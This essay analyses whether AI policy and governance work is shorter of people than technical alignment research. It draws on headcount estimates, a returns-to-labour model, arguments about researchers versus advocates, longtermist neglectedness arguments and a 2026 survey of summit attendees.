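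The number of people is larger than the number of FTEs. If the 60 FTEs of other officials come from people who spend a fifth of their time on this work, that is 300 people, and the total of about 400 FTEs becomes at least 640 people. Most of those 300 would probably not say they work in AI safety, and many may change jobs before the next important decision.

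## What it means for a field to be understaffed

People who call AI policy understaffed can mean at least four things:

1. Employers have jobs that they can't fill.
2. The field has fewer people than its task needs.
3. The field has few people considering how important its problem is.
4. One more worker would do more good there than in another field, such as technical alignment.

A field that is understaffed in one of these senses often isn't in another. In 2017 the few groups hiring in AI policy could probably fill their jobs easily, even though Brundage thought the field badly needed people. Conversely, a trade association might struggle for six months to hire a lawyer to fight an AI copyright case, but whoever takes the job will do nothing about severe risks. And very few people work on preventing supervolcano eruptions, which could cause famine around the world, but one more might achieve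 little because nobody knows a practical way to stop an eruption.

### Jobs that employers can't fill

Economists usually use "shortage" to mean something close to unfilled jobs. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says an occupation has a shortage when employers want more workers than are available. In a competitive market, a shortage shouldn't last long, because employers will raise pay or improve conditions until they find people. But it can last if demand keeps growing faster than supply, an explanation the institute takes from studies in the 1950s. AI policy could have this kind of lasting shortage, because governments have recently started to want officials who understand AI, and such people take years to train.

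A few vacancies are normal in any field because people change jobs. How long posts stay open and whether employers are raising pay to fill them are more informative. But pay is a poor signal in AI policy because governments often can't raise it. If a post at the UK's AI Security Institute stays open for a year, the reason may just be the £145,000 limit on most salaries there.

The bigger problem with this meaning is that it counts only the demand employers are willing to pay for. Most people who would benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe never hire anyone to reduce it, so the number of jobs depends on legislatures and a few funders. That number could be far too low even if every post were filled within a week.

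### How many people the task needs

The reader who asked Hilton how many people there ought to be wanted to know whether 80,000 Hours would like its 400 to become 500 or 500,000. McAleese later replied that a few thousand FTEs seemed to be the minimum, judging by what similar problems had needed in the past. In the comments on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, he gave four projects for comparison:

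| Project | Approximate staff |
|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | 2,000 researchers and 3,000 people in manufacturing and logistics |
| Human Genome Project | 3,000 researchers |
| ITER, an experimental fusion reactor | 2,000 engineers and scientists, 5,000 people in total |
| CERN and its Large Hadron Collider | 3,000 researchers on site, 15,000 collaborators worldwide |

McAleese got these numbers from ChatGPT with web search, so they are rough. He chose the projects because they were technical, fairly recent and focused on a specific challenge. He also gave two extremes, the Apollo programme with about 400,000 people and the law of gravitation with one (Newton). It isn't obvious that AI safety is more like the four projects in the table than like either of these.

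At best, the four projects show that a few thousand people can make progress on a hard technical problem, but a few hundred might be able to as well. To support a minimum size, McAleese would need examples of similar projects that failed because they were too small. One reader accepted that a few thousand people might be enough, but thought having too few would be much worse than having too many.

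The benchmark is weaker still for policy, because all four projects are scientific or technical. The people sequencing the human genome knew what a finished genome would look like, and they didn't face paid lobbyists trying to stop them. The number of advocates needed to pass a bill depends partly on how many people its opponents hire. For officials, a better method would be to estimate the workload from how many models a regulator must examine each year and how long each examination takes, for example.

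Even if the benchmark is right, it is unclear whether the field has reached it. McAleese's 2025 total of 1,100 is a little over a third of 3,000. But 80,000 Hours, using a somewhat broader definition of these problems, estimated in 2026 that a few thousand people were already working on them, which would meet the benchmark's minimum. The benchmark also doesn't separate policy from technical work, so it can't show which of them is further from having enough people.

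### From importance to marginal value

A field with few people for the importance of its problem is not necessarily one where another worker would do a lot of good. The difference is solvability, as the supervolcano example suggests. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores problems on scale, neglectedness and solvability. The three can be defined so that they multiply together:

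- Scale is the good done by solving 1% of the problem.
- Solvability is the percentage of the problem that people would solve with 1% more resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage that one more person adds to the resources.

The framework that 80,000 Hours uses multiplies scale, neglectedness and solvability to estimate the good that one more person does. Someone who says that AI policy is important and has only 500 people has covered scale and neglectedness, but still needs to argue that a larger field would solve more of the problem. 80,000 Hours says that the framework has several weaknesses and is only one of the tools it uses.

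A headcount measures how neglected a field is. One more person adds 1% to a field of 100 and 0.1% to a field of 1,000. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese justified his count by writing that the value of extra work in an area is proportional to how neglected the area is. That is true only if a 1% increase in staff does the same amount of good whatever the field's size.

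### Logarithmic returns

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued that this is a good approximation for areas that contain many different problems. His main example was a field of research, but he also mentioned lobbying for a range of related policy changes.

Suppose AI policy consists of 30 separate problems, all equally valuable to solve. Ten take about one year of work each, ten take about ten years each, and ten take about 100 years each. If people solve the easiest ones first, the first ten problems take 10 years of work in total, the next ten take 100, and the last ten take 1,000. Each batch does as much good as the one before but takes ten times as much work. The total good therefore grows roughly as the logarithm of the total work, rising by a fixed amount each time the work grows about tenfold.

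Cotton-Barratt makes three assumptions to get this result. The difficulty of the problems must vary over several orders of magnitude, harder problems must not be systematically more or less valuable, and no single solution can be worth far more than all the others. The result doesn't require people to tackle the problems in the best order. He also tried a model in which people work on every problem at once, and returns fell only slightly more slowly. In one version, the value of extra work fell to about a quarter after a fivefold increase in resources, compared with a fifth under logarithmic returns.

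If V is the value that a field produces and n is the number of people in it, then:

V = k ln n

Here k measures how much good the field does for each percentage increase in its staff, so it combines scale and solvability. The slope of ln n is 1/n, so one more worker adds about k/n. An extra policy worker is then worth more than an extra technical worker if

k(policy) / k(technical) > n(policy) / n(technical)

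The right-hand side is 0.33 with McAleese's rounded figures for 2022 (100 people in policy and 300 in technical work) and 0.79 with his first published totals for 2025 (489 and 620). An extra policy worker in 2022 was therefore worth more than an extra technical worker if expanding policy by 1% did more than a third as much good as expanding technical work by 1%. By 2025, that threshold had risen to about four-fifths.

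The next table shows how many extra technical workers one extra policy worker is worth, depending on how k compares between the two fields.

| k(policy) / k(technical) | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 2.5 |

Todd's view that non-technical work was equally important and more neglected corresponds roughly to the row where the ratio is 1. Someone who still holds it should still prefer policy, but the advantage has fallen from 200% to about 27%. Someone who thinks k is half as large for policy should have preferred policy in 2022 and technical work in 2025. So the claim that policy is more understaffed, in the sense of marginal value, used to be true on a wide range of views about importance and now requires policy to be nearly as important as technical work. (The change was probably smaller than the table suggests, because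 McAleese's 2022 list left out more policy staff. With the rough correction for this, the 2022 threshold was already about 0.5.)

Nobody has measured k for either field, and reasonable people could easily disagree about the ratio by a factor of two or more. That uncertainty is larger than most of the known errors in the 2025 headcounts.

Another easy mistake is to change n without changing k. If someone compares only the roughly 270 applied workers in McAleese's list with his 604 technical staff, the threshold falls to 0.45, but k(policy) must then cover only the value of applied work. Including the value of strategy researchers' work without counting the researchers themselves makes applied policy look more understaffed than it is.

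### How far to trust the formula

The formula uses the number of people working now, but Cotton-Barratt's argument is about all the work a field has done so far. Policy grew later, so it has less accumulated work than you'd expect from its current size. If both fields grew at steady percentage rates in the three years between McAleese's two counts, policy accumulated about 735 person-years of work in that time and technical alignment about 1,320. That lowers the threshold from 0.79 to 0.56, which favors policy. Including the years before 2022 would probably lower it further.

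Returns may also diminish more slowly than a logarithm implies. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Open Philanthropy treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but that in 2021 it used a flatter curve for GiveWell, a charity evaluator. On that curve, one more worker is worth k/n^0.375 instead of k/n, and the thresholds become 0.66 for 2022 and 0.91 for 2025. Cotton-Barratt also cites a study that found that the number of first-rate contributors in young fields grows as the square root of the total number of contributors. A square root would give thresholds of 0.58 and 0.89. If either curve is right, headcounts matter less than the logarithmic formula suggests, and the choice depends more on which work is more important.

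The assumption that no solution is worth far more than the others seems doubtful for policy, where one treaty or one law on frontier models might matter more than everything else the field does. If so, the actual benefits would come in sudden jumps. But Cotton-Barratt argues that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the expected benefit of working on it often still grows roughly logarithmically. So the formula may be acceptable for estimating the expected benefit of another worker, even if it describes the actual results badly.

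Very small fields are another exception. A lone advocate has nobody to share contacts with and can't specialise, so the fifth person in a group may add more than the second did. *A cause can be too neglected* gives this as a reason for caution about choosing the smallest field. 80,000 Hours thinks returns might increase at very small scales but isn't sure even of that. Policy as a whole is presumably well past this stage, though a particular topic or country may not be.

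### Workers who aren't average

The formula compares average new workers in the two fields, but few people would be equally good at both jobs. With equal values of k and the 2025 totals, policy's advantage is only 27%. Someone who would be average at policy but one and a half times as productive as the average technical researcher would therefore contribute more in technical work. In 2022, that person would have needed to be more than three times as productive as the average technical researcher for the same to be true.

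Differences in personal fit are often much larger than 27%. A gifted mathematician who dreads meetings may be several times better at interpretability research than at lobbying, and the reverse may be true of a former congressional aide who can't program. Knowing which field is more understaffed hardly helps either of them choose. It is more useful to people who could do both jobs about equally well, and to funders, who can hire different people for each.

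The formula also wrongly assumes that every additional worker does some good. An advocate who exaggerates the evidence can make a legislator less willing to meet the next group, and a badly designed rule can be hard to repeal. If nine out of ten new policy workers do the average amount of good and the tenth does five times that much harm, the average new worker adds only 0.4 of what the formula predicts, and the advantage of 1.27 falls to about 0.5. These numbers are invented, but they show that a small risk of serious harm can matter more than the difference in headcounts. Technical research needs the same discount, because it can make AI systems more capable before anyone can control them.

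A new worker may also not increase n at all. If a think tank has money for one post and 80 good applicants, the person who gets it displaces the runner-up. If the runner-up would have been 90% as good, the successful applicant adds about a tenth of a worker's output in the post, plus whatever good the runner-up now does elsewhere, minus whatever good the successful applicant would have done in another job. The last two amounts are hard to estimate. Vacancies matter because someone who takes a job that would otherwise stay empty displaces nobody.

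Filling more posts may take more money or managers rather than more applicants. An experienced manager who lets an organisation take on four juniors adds far more than one worker, provided that someone pays the juniors. A fifth junior with nobody to supervise her may add almost nothing. So a field can be understaffed at senior level and overstaffed at junior level at the same time.

### Researchers who depend on advocates

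Another complication is that some work is useful only if other people use it. Green-Lowe bases his case for hiring advocates instead of researchers on this. He thinks the largest team should do the work closest to the goal, with fewer people in supporting roles, because a supporter's value depends on how many people there are to support.

Green-Lowe's example is a building site. If 1,000 people are building houses, it makes sense for one of them to work full time as a surveyor, since even a small improvement in the layout helps everyone else. If there are only two people, both should build. If there are five surveyors and one carpenter, a surveyor should retrain as a carpenter, even if retraining takes six months of a one-year project. In AI governance, he sees the researchers as the surveyors and the advocates as the carpenters.

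Green-Lowe doesn't think technical alignment has the same problem. AI developers want reliable systems, so a good and affordable safety technique should spread with little promotion. A good policy proposal faces opposition from companies and has to compete for officials' attention. He imagines a congressional aide who works 3,000 hours a year on six policy areas, with 20 topics in each area and 25 proposals on each topic. That leaves one hour a year per proposal, or perhaps 20 or 30 minutes after interruptions.

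Green-Lowe summarises the argument by saying that the value of AI governance work is something like the quality of its ideas times the power of its advocacy. If either is zero, so is the result. A slightly more general version uses the number of researchers, R, and the number of advocates, A:

V = R^a × A^b

Value rises by about a% when the number of researchers grows by 1%, and by about b% when the number of advocates does. An extra advocate therefore adds about bV/A, and an extra researcher about aV/R. If a and b are equal, an extra advocate is worth about R/A extra researchers. With Green-Lowe's US figures, that is 202.5/55.75, or about 3.6.

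This applies only to the first few people who switch. If 20 researchers became advocates, the figure would be 2.4. If about 73 did, it would be 1, and each group would have 129 people. V would then be about 48% higher than now if both exponents are 1, or 22% higher if both are 0.5. So the formula supports hiring more advocates, but it supports Green-Lowe's stronger conclusion, that advocates should outnumber researchers, only if b is larger than a.

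His general rule about supporting roles doesn't establish this either. Air forces have more mechanics than pilots because each aircraft needs a lot of maintenance. If policy research is similarly laborious, a could be larger than b. The present division of staff would be right if a were 3.6 times b, but nobody has measured either exponent.

The formula also uses the number of researchers to measure the quality of ideas. If 200 researchers have produced only two or three proposals worth passing, the next good idea may be more useful than another advocate. And if the proposals are harmful, quality is negative and stronger advocacy makes the result worse. Green-Lowe replies that the best current policies are clearly better than nothing. One example is requiring developers to get a second opinion from an auditor, insurer or regulator before they deploy a billion-dollar model. He also thinks that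 whether a policy passes depends more on timing and political support than on its exact quality. That seems right, but it is also a reason for caution, because it means that strong advocates can get bad policies passed.

How long research stays useful matters too. A good design for an audit law might be useful for 20 years, while a conversation with a congressional aide may be worth little once the aide changes jobs. This favours research, but it also gives today's advocates a stock of older ideas to promote. Suppose this stock equals four years of research at the current rate, which is plausible for a field that has grown quickly, and the number of advocates stays the same. With equal exponents, an extra year of research is then worth more than an extra year of advocacy if the research stays useful for more than about 15 years (4 × 3.6).

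Whether the field needs more advocates or more researchers depends largely on when very advanced AI arrives. Green-Lowe expects superintelligence by about the mid-2030s even if progress slows. On that view, research done in 2025 has only about ten years to be useful, which favours advocacy. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2060 could reasonably prefer research. Fast growth in the number of advocates would also favour research, because more people could use each idea.

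Personal fit also limits this comparison. Green-Lowe says the best advocates are typically extroverts who enjoy meeting strangers, traits that are uncommon among people who chose to spend long hours reading and writing alone. If an advocate is worth 3.6 researchers, an average researcher should switch only if she would be at least 28% as good as the average advocate. Most could probably reach that level with some training, though a few would be bad enough at advocacy to do harm.

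Policy and technical work depend on each other in a similar way. A law that requires companies to test for dangerous abilities achieves little until good tests exist, so progress in evaluations raises k for policy. Companies may not use a safety technique that makes a model 30% more expensive to run until a law requires it. Hiring more people in one field can therefore increase the need for people in the other.

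## The argument that longtermist problems are understaffed in general

Some longtermists expect AI policy and technical alignment to be short of people before they have seen a headcount of either. They think society neglects nearly every problem whose victims mostly haven't been born yet. The argument is roughly:

1. Future people can't vote, lobby or buy anything, so politicians and companies have little reason to serve them.
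2. Protecting future people is a public good. Everyone benefits whether or not they paid for it, so no country or company gets back the full value of what it spends.
3. Because of 1 and 2, this work gets much less effort than it is worth.
4. Where people have done little work, one more worker achieves more.

Conclusion: Problems that mainly affect the long-term future are understaffed.

Premise 1 comes from the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. The Conversation's review quotes the passage, including his conclusion that future people are "utterly disenfranchised". In *Longtermist political philosophy*, Barrett and Schmidt conclude more cautiously from the same facts that if there are ways to improve the distant future, it would be surprising if people were already pursuing all of them. That is weaker than premise 3, because a society could miss some good options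 and still spend about the right amount overall.

### Votes, markets and public goods

Premise 1 is true with a few exceptions. The 2026 blog post "What We Owe the Future", which shares its title with MacAskill's book, cites Oposa v. Factoran (1993), in which the Philippine Supreme Court let a group of children sue the government on behalf of future generations. Wales and Hungary have also created commissioners to represent future people. The post still argues that legislators have no electoral reason to make sacrifices for people who can't vote.

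Future generations' lack of a vote matters less if current voters care about them, as parents do when they vote for schools on behalf of small children. Most people do seem to care about distant generations, but this concern is easy to overlook. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites a survey in which 23% of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

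Premise 2 is easier to defend. Shulman and Thornley imagine a $1 trillion measure that cuts the risk of a global catastrophe over the next decade by 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. On their cautious figures, the measure would be worth about $646 billion to the United States, so the country shouldn't pay for it alone. A group of countries that shared the cost would find the measure worth buying, but if they can't agree on how to divide the cost, nobody will buy it.

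### Why present people don't pay

The step from the first two premises to the third is less secure, because a global catastrophe would also kill people who are alive now and can vote. Shulman and Thornley estimate what Americans should be willing to pay for a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters:

- If the measures cut the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, they save about 180,000 American lives in expectation.
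- At $7 million per life, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion.
- About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive, which leaves $517 billion.

The measures would cost less than $400 billion, so they pass an ordinary cost-benefit test even if it gives no weight to future people. Shulman and Thornley estimate that the benefits are over 20 times the cost under less cautious assumptions.

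Future people's lack of a vote can't fully explain the neglect, because living voters are also failing to get safety measures that are worth the price to them. Shulman and Thornley give several reasons for this. People find it hard to grasp how likely or how bad a global catastrophe is. Someone who works for a safer world takes on much of the burden but gets a tiny part of the benefit. Politicians gain little by proposing safety measures when few voters know about the risks. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* reports a survey in which over 30% of Americans put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1 in 10 million, far lower than the estimates of most researchers who study it.

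A longtermist can reply that this only replaces premise 1 with a better one, namely that present people underinvest in their own safety and the absence of future people widens the gap. This seems right, but it changes what the argument implies. Neglect that comes from ignorance could end fairly quickly, since people can learn about a danger to themselves, whereas future people will never get a vote. The argument needs the original premise only for what Shulman and Thornley call "pure longtermist goods", such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. AI policy isn't one of these, because an AI catastrophe could happen within the lifetimes of most people alive today.

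Shulman and Thornley also think most of the understaffing would disappear if governments served their present citizens well. The best measures pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and later measures add less because they overlap with earlier ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Safer research might halve the first probability, and early detection might halve the second. Whichever measure is adopted first removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, and the other then removes only 0.25.

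The calculation for the whole set of measures is little help in judging spending on AI, because AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in listed costs and nearly all the rest is for biosecurity. At the same valuation, spending $10 billion on AI safety and governance is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points. Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), puts the existential risk from AI at 10% over a century, or about 1% per decade if it is constant. The $10 billion would then need to remove only about 0.15% of one decade's risk from AI.

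For someone who thinks the risk is 100 times smaller, the same money would have to remove 15% of it, which is a lot to expect. So premise 3 depends heavily on how large the risk is. 80,000 Hours concedes that published estimates are probably biased upwards, since people who study these risks usually chose to because they thought the risks were important.

### Whether a small field means that little can be done

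Premise 4 fails when there is nothing useful to do about a problem, as may be the case with supervolcanoes. A field may be small because sensible people looked at the problem and decided to work on something else.

The best reply is that it depends on why the field is small. A small field suggests that a problem is hard to solve if many people tried and gave up, but it is little evidence either way if ignorance or poor incentives kept people out, as proponents of the argument claim. Asteroids are an encouraging example. They get little attention, but NASA has tested technology for deflecting them, and 80,000 Hours' *Longtermism* says that detecting them has arguably been extremely cost-effective.

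This reply only partly works, because poor incentives also make the problem harder to solve. If politicians ignore catastrophes because voters don't reward them for acting, each new advocate will face the same politicians. Technical researchers face a similar difficulty when competing companies skip safety measures that would slow them down. So the more someone blames incentives for the neglect, the less they should expect from one more worker. Ignorance is a more hopeful explanation, since a new worker can inform people. Hilton, in a 2022 profile of AI risk, called the problem "moderately tractable" but was highly uncertain about it.

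### Arriving too early

People who start working on a problem early may not know enough to help. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Eunice Newton Foote, an amateur scientist who discovered that carbon dioxide heats up more than ordinary air in sunlight. In 1857 she wrote that an atmosphere of the gas would make the Earth hot, but she could hardly have foreseen how much fossil fuel people would burn. A hundred climate advocates would have had very little to ask for then, but a lot by the 1970s, when climate models were starting to predict warming reliably. The value of one more worker can therefore be low even when a field is almost empty, and rise as people learn more. Flynn's 2017 advice to wait before pushing for AI policies rested on a similar worry.

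Early workers can reply that somebody has to produce the knowledge that later workers need, and that they can also train people. In the discussion of Hilton's profile, one explanation for the field's small size was a shortage of mentors, since the field had barely existed ten years before. A few more people in 2012 would have made it easier to teach newcomers in 2022. This is a good case for hiring people who will learn or teach, but a weaker one for hiring people to campaign before anyone knows what to campaign for. AI policy in 2026 looks more like climate policy in the 1970s than in 1857, because the dangerous abilities are starting to appear and governments are already writing rules.

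### Effects that nobody can foresee

A more fundamental objection is that nobody can tell whether an action helps the far future. Going to the shop on Thursday instead of Friday might change which people are born, and eventually change history. Philosophers call this problem "cluelessness". If the long-run effects of AI policy are this obscure, nobody has grounds for saying that one more worker does good, so a small headcount is not a reason to join the field.

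80,000 Hours answers with an argument from Hilary Greaves, a philosopher who also advises the organisation. She argues that cluelessness affects every choice. For example, no one knows what effects giving cash to a poor family will have in a thousand years. Preventing extinction may be the exception, because deflecting an asteroid that would have killed everyone at least gives humanity a chance at a future, even if the details of that future remain unknown.

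The journalist Kelsey Piper supports work to prevent extinction but is sceptical of other attempts to improve the long-term future, such as shaping its values, which she considers less tractable. She asks how many people have founded institutions that outlived them and then adopted quite different values.

Greaves's reply works better for goals than for methods. Avoiding extinction is a clear enough goal, but whether a particular AI law makes extinction less likely is much less clear. A law that slows down careful developers might let careless ones take the lead. Deflecting an asteroid has fewer side effects of this kind. Shulman and Thornley's argument is based on deaths in the next decade, so someone who is clueless only about the distant future can still rely on it. But anyone who is clueless about whether AI policy reduces risk in the next decade has no reason to think the field is understaffed.

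### Comparisons with climate, biosecurity and nuclear risk

Advocates often support premise 3 by comparing AI with other problems. For example, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* compares the number of organisations working on climate and AI. The UN climate convention had admitted 3,907 non-governmental organisations (NGOs) as observers by the COP 30 climate conference in 2025, while McAleese counts about 45 non-technical AI safety organisations with roughly 500 people. That is about 87 climate NGOs for every non-technical AI safety organisation.

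The post admits that the comparison is loose, because the climate observers include industry groups and all kinds of NGOs, while the AI figure includes only organisations that work on safety. It also has a looser count for AI, though it uses it for something else. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance received 1,534 written submissions. A reader of the post used an AI model to check them and found that 108 raised loss of control or similar concerns. Depending on which of these numbers one uses, the gap can be very large or quite small:

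| Count for AI | Number | Climate observers for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Non-technical AI safety organisations | 45 | 87 |
| UN submissions that raise loss of control or similar concerns | 108 | 36 |
| All UN submissions | 1,534 | 2.5 |

The last row is closest to the way the UN counts climate organisations, although some of the submissions came from governments and international bodies. Nobody seems to have counted only the climate organisations that focus on extreme warming, which would match the first row. Organisations also vary in size, so 87 times as many organisations doesn't necessarily mean 87 times as many people. The environmental movement is over 50 years old, while most of the AI organisations started in the last five years.

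The next table shows yearly spending on each problem divided by Ord's estimate of the existential risk from it over the next century.

| Problem | Yearly spending | Existential risk | Spending per percentage point of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Over $300 billion | 1 in 1,000 | Over $3 trillion |
| Engineered pandemics | $3 billion (US only, 2019) | 1 in 30 | $900 million |
| AI | $50 million (2020) | 1 in 10 | $5 million |

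The climate figure is a rough, undated one from 80,000 Hours, which a reader repeats in a comment on *the case for reducing existential risk*. The biosecurity figure is from Shulman and Thornley, and the AI figure is from Hilton.

On these numbers, AI is by far the most neglected of the three. That would still be true if AI spending had grown tenfold since 2020, or if the risk from AI were only 0.5%, as Hilton says some experts estimate. If both were true, AI would get about $1 billion per percentage point and be about as neglected as pandemics. Spending has grown. Shulman and Thornley put it below $100 million a year, but McAleese's 1,100 people would cost $165 million a year at $150,000 each.

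The table also overstates spending on extinction risk from climate change and biological threats, because most of that money buys other things. Clean energy is valuable for preventing ordinary floods and droughts as well as the worst outcomes. Shulman and Thornley note that much of the American biosecurity budget does little against the most extreme biological threats, so the table should count less than $3 billion for biosecurity.

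Nuclear risk is missing from the table because Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how much governments already spend on reducing it. Any estimate would be hard to interpret, since the same defence ministries maintain the warheads and the safeguards against launching them by accident. Longtermism doesn't favour more work on every catastrophe equally. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from one at only 0.1%. Reducing nuclear risk therefore looks less urgent to someone who cares mainly about the far future, though it is a good way to save people alive today. Shulman and Thornley expect that a strongly longtermist government with a fixed budget would move some money from nuclear risk to AI and pandemics.

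### A large share of a small group

The world neglects AI risk, but longtermists do not. When Hilton published his 2022 count of about 300 people, a reader asked how the number could be so low when AI had been at the top of the effective altruist agenda for most of a decade. Another person replied with a guess that there were up to 10,000 engaged effective altruists, of whom perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 focused on longtermism or existential risk. They concluded that 10% of this smaller group worked full time on AI, but 300 people would be 15% to 30% of it, if they all belonged to it.

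How much good one more worker would do depends on the size of the problem and on everything the world already does about it, whether or not longtermists do it. By this standard 300 people were very few, about one in every 27 million people alive. But a comparison with the world's population should also count everyone's work on the problem. Officials, company staff and academics probably do about half of the applied policy work on severe AI risks, and many of them may never have heard of longtermism.

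The narrower group is the right one to count when asking about recruitment. In 2022 there were between 700 and 1,700 longtermists who didn't already work on AI. If all of them had switched, the field would have had at most 2,000 people, fewer than the few thousand McAleese considers a minimum, and nobody in the group would have been left to work on pandemics. To grow much larger, the AI field therefore has to recruit people who aren't longtermists. Shulman and Thornley's argument is useful for recruiting them because anyone who wants to survive the next decade can accept it.

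Looking only at the narrower group can also mislead people who are choosing a cause. A longtermist whose friends nearly all work on AI might conclude that the field is full and choose biosecurity instead. That could be a good choice, but her friends' jobs are poor evidence for it. She needs to know how much the whole world does about each problem, and what she would add.

### Absolute and relative understaffing

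A field is absolutely understaffed if society would gain by moving more people into it from ordinary jobs, and relatively understaffed if one more worker would do more good there than in another field. Climate work could easily be absolutely understaffed despite its thousands of NGOs, because it protects future people and no country gets the full benefit of its own emissions cuts. It could still be overstaffed relative to AI work.

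The general argument is mostly that too few people work on these problems in absolute terms, and it is reasonably convincing for AI. Its best version relies more on present people's failure to protect themselves than on future people's lack of a vote. It also assumes that the risk is not tiny and that the work makes a catastrophe less likely. Someone who rejects either assumption has no reason to accept the conclusion, however few people work in the field.

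We can't use the argument to rank policy and technical work, because both protect the same people from the same catastrophe. The first three premises apply equally to an engineer who tests models and an advocate who lobbies for a law requiring those tests. Shulman and Thornley recommend that the US government fund alignment research, interpretability research and AI governance, and they give a single figure of up to $10 billion for all three.

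The general argument gives a funder a reason to expand both fields, and gives someone in an unrelated career a reason to consider joining one of them, but it doesn't help them choose which, because it is compatible with different ideal sizes for each field. In 2025, about 500 people worked in policy and about 600 in technical work. If the ideal number were 3,000 in each, both fields would be far too small, and policy would be slightly further from its ideal size. If the ideal numbers were 1,000 in policy and 6,000 in technical work, both would still be too small, but policy would only need to double, while technical work would need to grow tenfold.

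## Is policy shorter of people than technical work?

Many leading people in AI safety think that policy needs extra resources more than technical research does. The best evidence is a February 2026 survey of people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk work. Of those who responded, 59 let the organisers publish their answers. The evidence from hiring is more mixed, and some of it suggests a shortage of paid posts rather than people.

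### What the leaders' survey found

The survey asked people to choose up to three of 14 subfields as the most important "to direct significantly more resources to", and 58 people answered. The most popular choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy (which tries to influence AI companies) and China-US relations. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15%, or about nine people. If everyone had used all three votes at random, each subfield would have got about 21%.

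The list of options probably made technical research look less popular than it was, because it split policy work into several options and respondents could choose only three. Someone who thought policy only slightly more urgent than technical research could use all three votes on advocacy, corporate advocacy, and policy and governance.

The answers also depend on which danger people have in mind. Respondents rated whether the field should put more or less into particular risks, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). People using AI to take over, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Takeover by a misaligned AI scored −0.14. An AI that does what a dictator wants is aligned in the narrow sense, so technical alignment does little to prevent people from using AI to take over. Some of the preference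 for policy therefore probably comes from a growing worry about what people will do with AI that works as intended.

Respondents who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards less. The −0.14 is weak evidence because the question was ambiguous. Some respondents may have wanted every area to grow, while others may have assumed a fixed budget and felt they had to cut something. The question about subfields avoids this problem because it limited everyone to three choices. It still shows only where people would add resources, and a respondent who ranked technical research fourth might want to expand it too.

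The bigger weakness is how attendees were selected. One critic guessed that the kind of people the organisers invited represent about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. He also complained that the organisers had circulated memos in which prominent people promoted some of the priorities attendees then endorsed. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

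It is hard to say which way the selection of respondents biases the comparison between policy and technical work. Another critic listed groups with different views, including academic machine-learning researchers, people close to Anthropic, Pause AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). More academics would probably have added votes for technical research, while more people from Pause AI or MIRI, which both put a lot of effort into public campaigning, would probably have added votes for advocacy. The survey is good evidence of what one influential group thinks, including people who affect where money goes.

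Two later publications use the survey result as support. 80,000 Hours cites it in its review of advocacy careers, and *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reproduces the survey's chart. Neither citation is independent evidence for the result.

### The case for policy

In 2025 the research organisation Rethink Priorities commissioned Michael Dickens to look for neglected projects in AI safety. The executive summary of his review puts funding for implementation, including advocacy and communication, at less than 10% of funding for all research. This compares implementation with research rather than policy with technical work, because "all research" includes policy research.

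The figure is also very rough. The summary, which Rethink Priorities prepared, attributes it to "quick estimates", and Dickens writes in the review that he made no serious attempt to measure the volume of work in each area. He decided to concentrate on advocacy before doing most of the review, mainly because he already thought it was neglected. He doubted that he would have recommended any alignment projects even if he had looked for them. His review is a useful argument for advocacy, but he didn't test whether advocacy is more neglected than alignment research.

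Dickens's strongest argument is that if a donor stays out of technical research, other funders with similar aims will still support it, whereas most of the other funders in advocacy are opponents. AI companies spend a lot on technical safety research because they want their products to be reliable. They also spend money on policy, but he thinks most of it goes toward opposing safety rules.

He also argues from timing, as Green-Lowe does. He doesn't expect to have the 10 to 20 years that people would ideally spend developing the field of AI policy before campaigning. This is a good reason to prefer advocacy to slow policy research, but it doesn't clearly favour advocacy over technical work. An engineer who improves a test for dangerous abilities this year can help with next year's models, whereas a bill may take two years to pass and longer to enforce.

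The head of CeSIA argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that companies and governments aren't using the safeguards they already have. He declares an interest, since CeSIA does the kind of advocacy he recommends. One of his better pieces of evidence is a rating by SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' safety practices. The highest score is 35%, for Anthropic, but a company that copied the best practice found at each of its competitors would score 59%. The 24-point gap is a rough measure of how much the best company could improve by adopting existing practices. The remaining 41 points are for things no company does yet, some of which may need research.

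According to the essay, this is because most policymakers have never heard the case for worrying. Its author estimates that more than half of the 100 to 1,000 most influential ones have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. He thinks at least a third of the policymakers at the international meetings he attends don't know that serious people consider it a big problem. These are one advocate's impressions, but he has met many more of these officials than most readers have.

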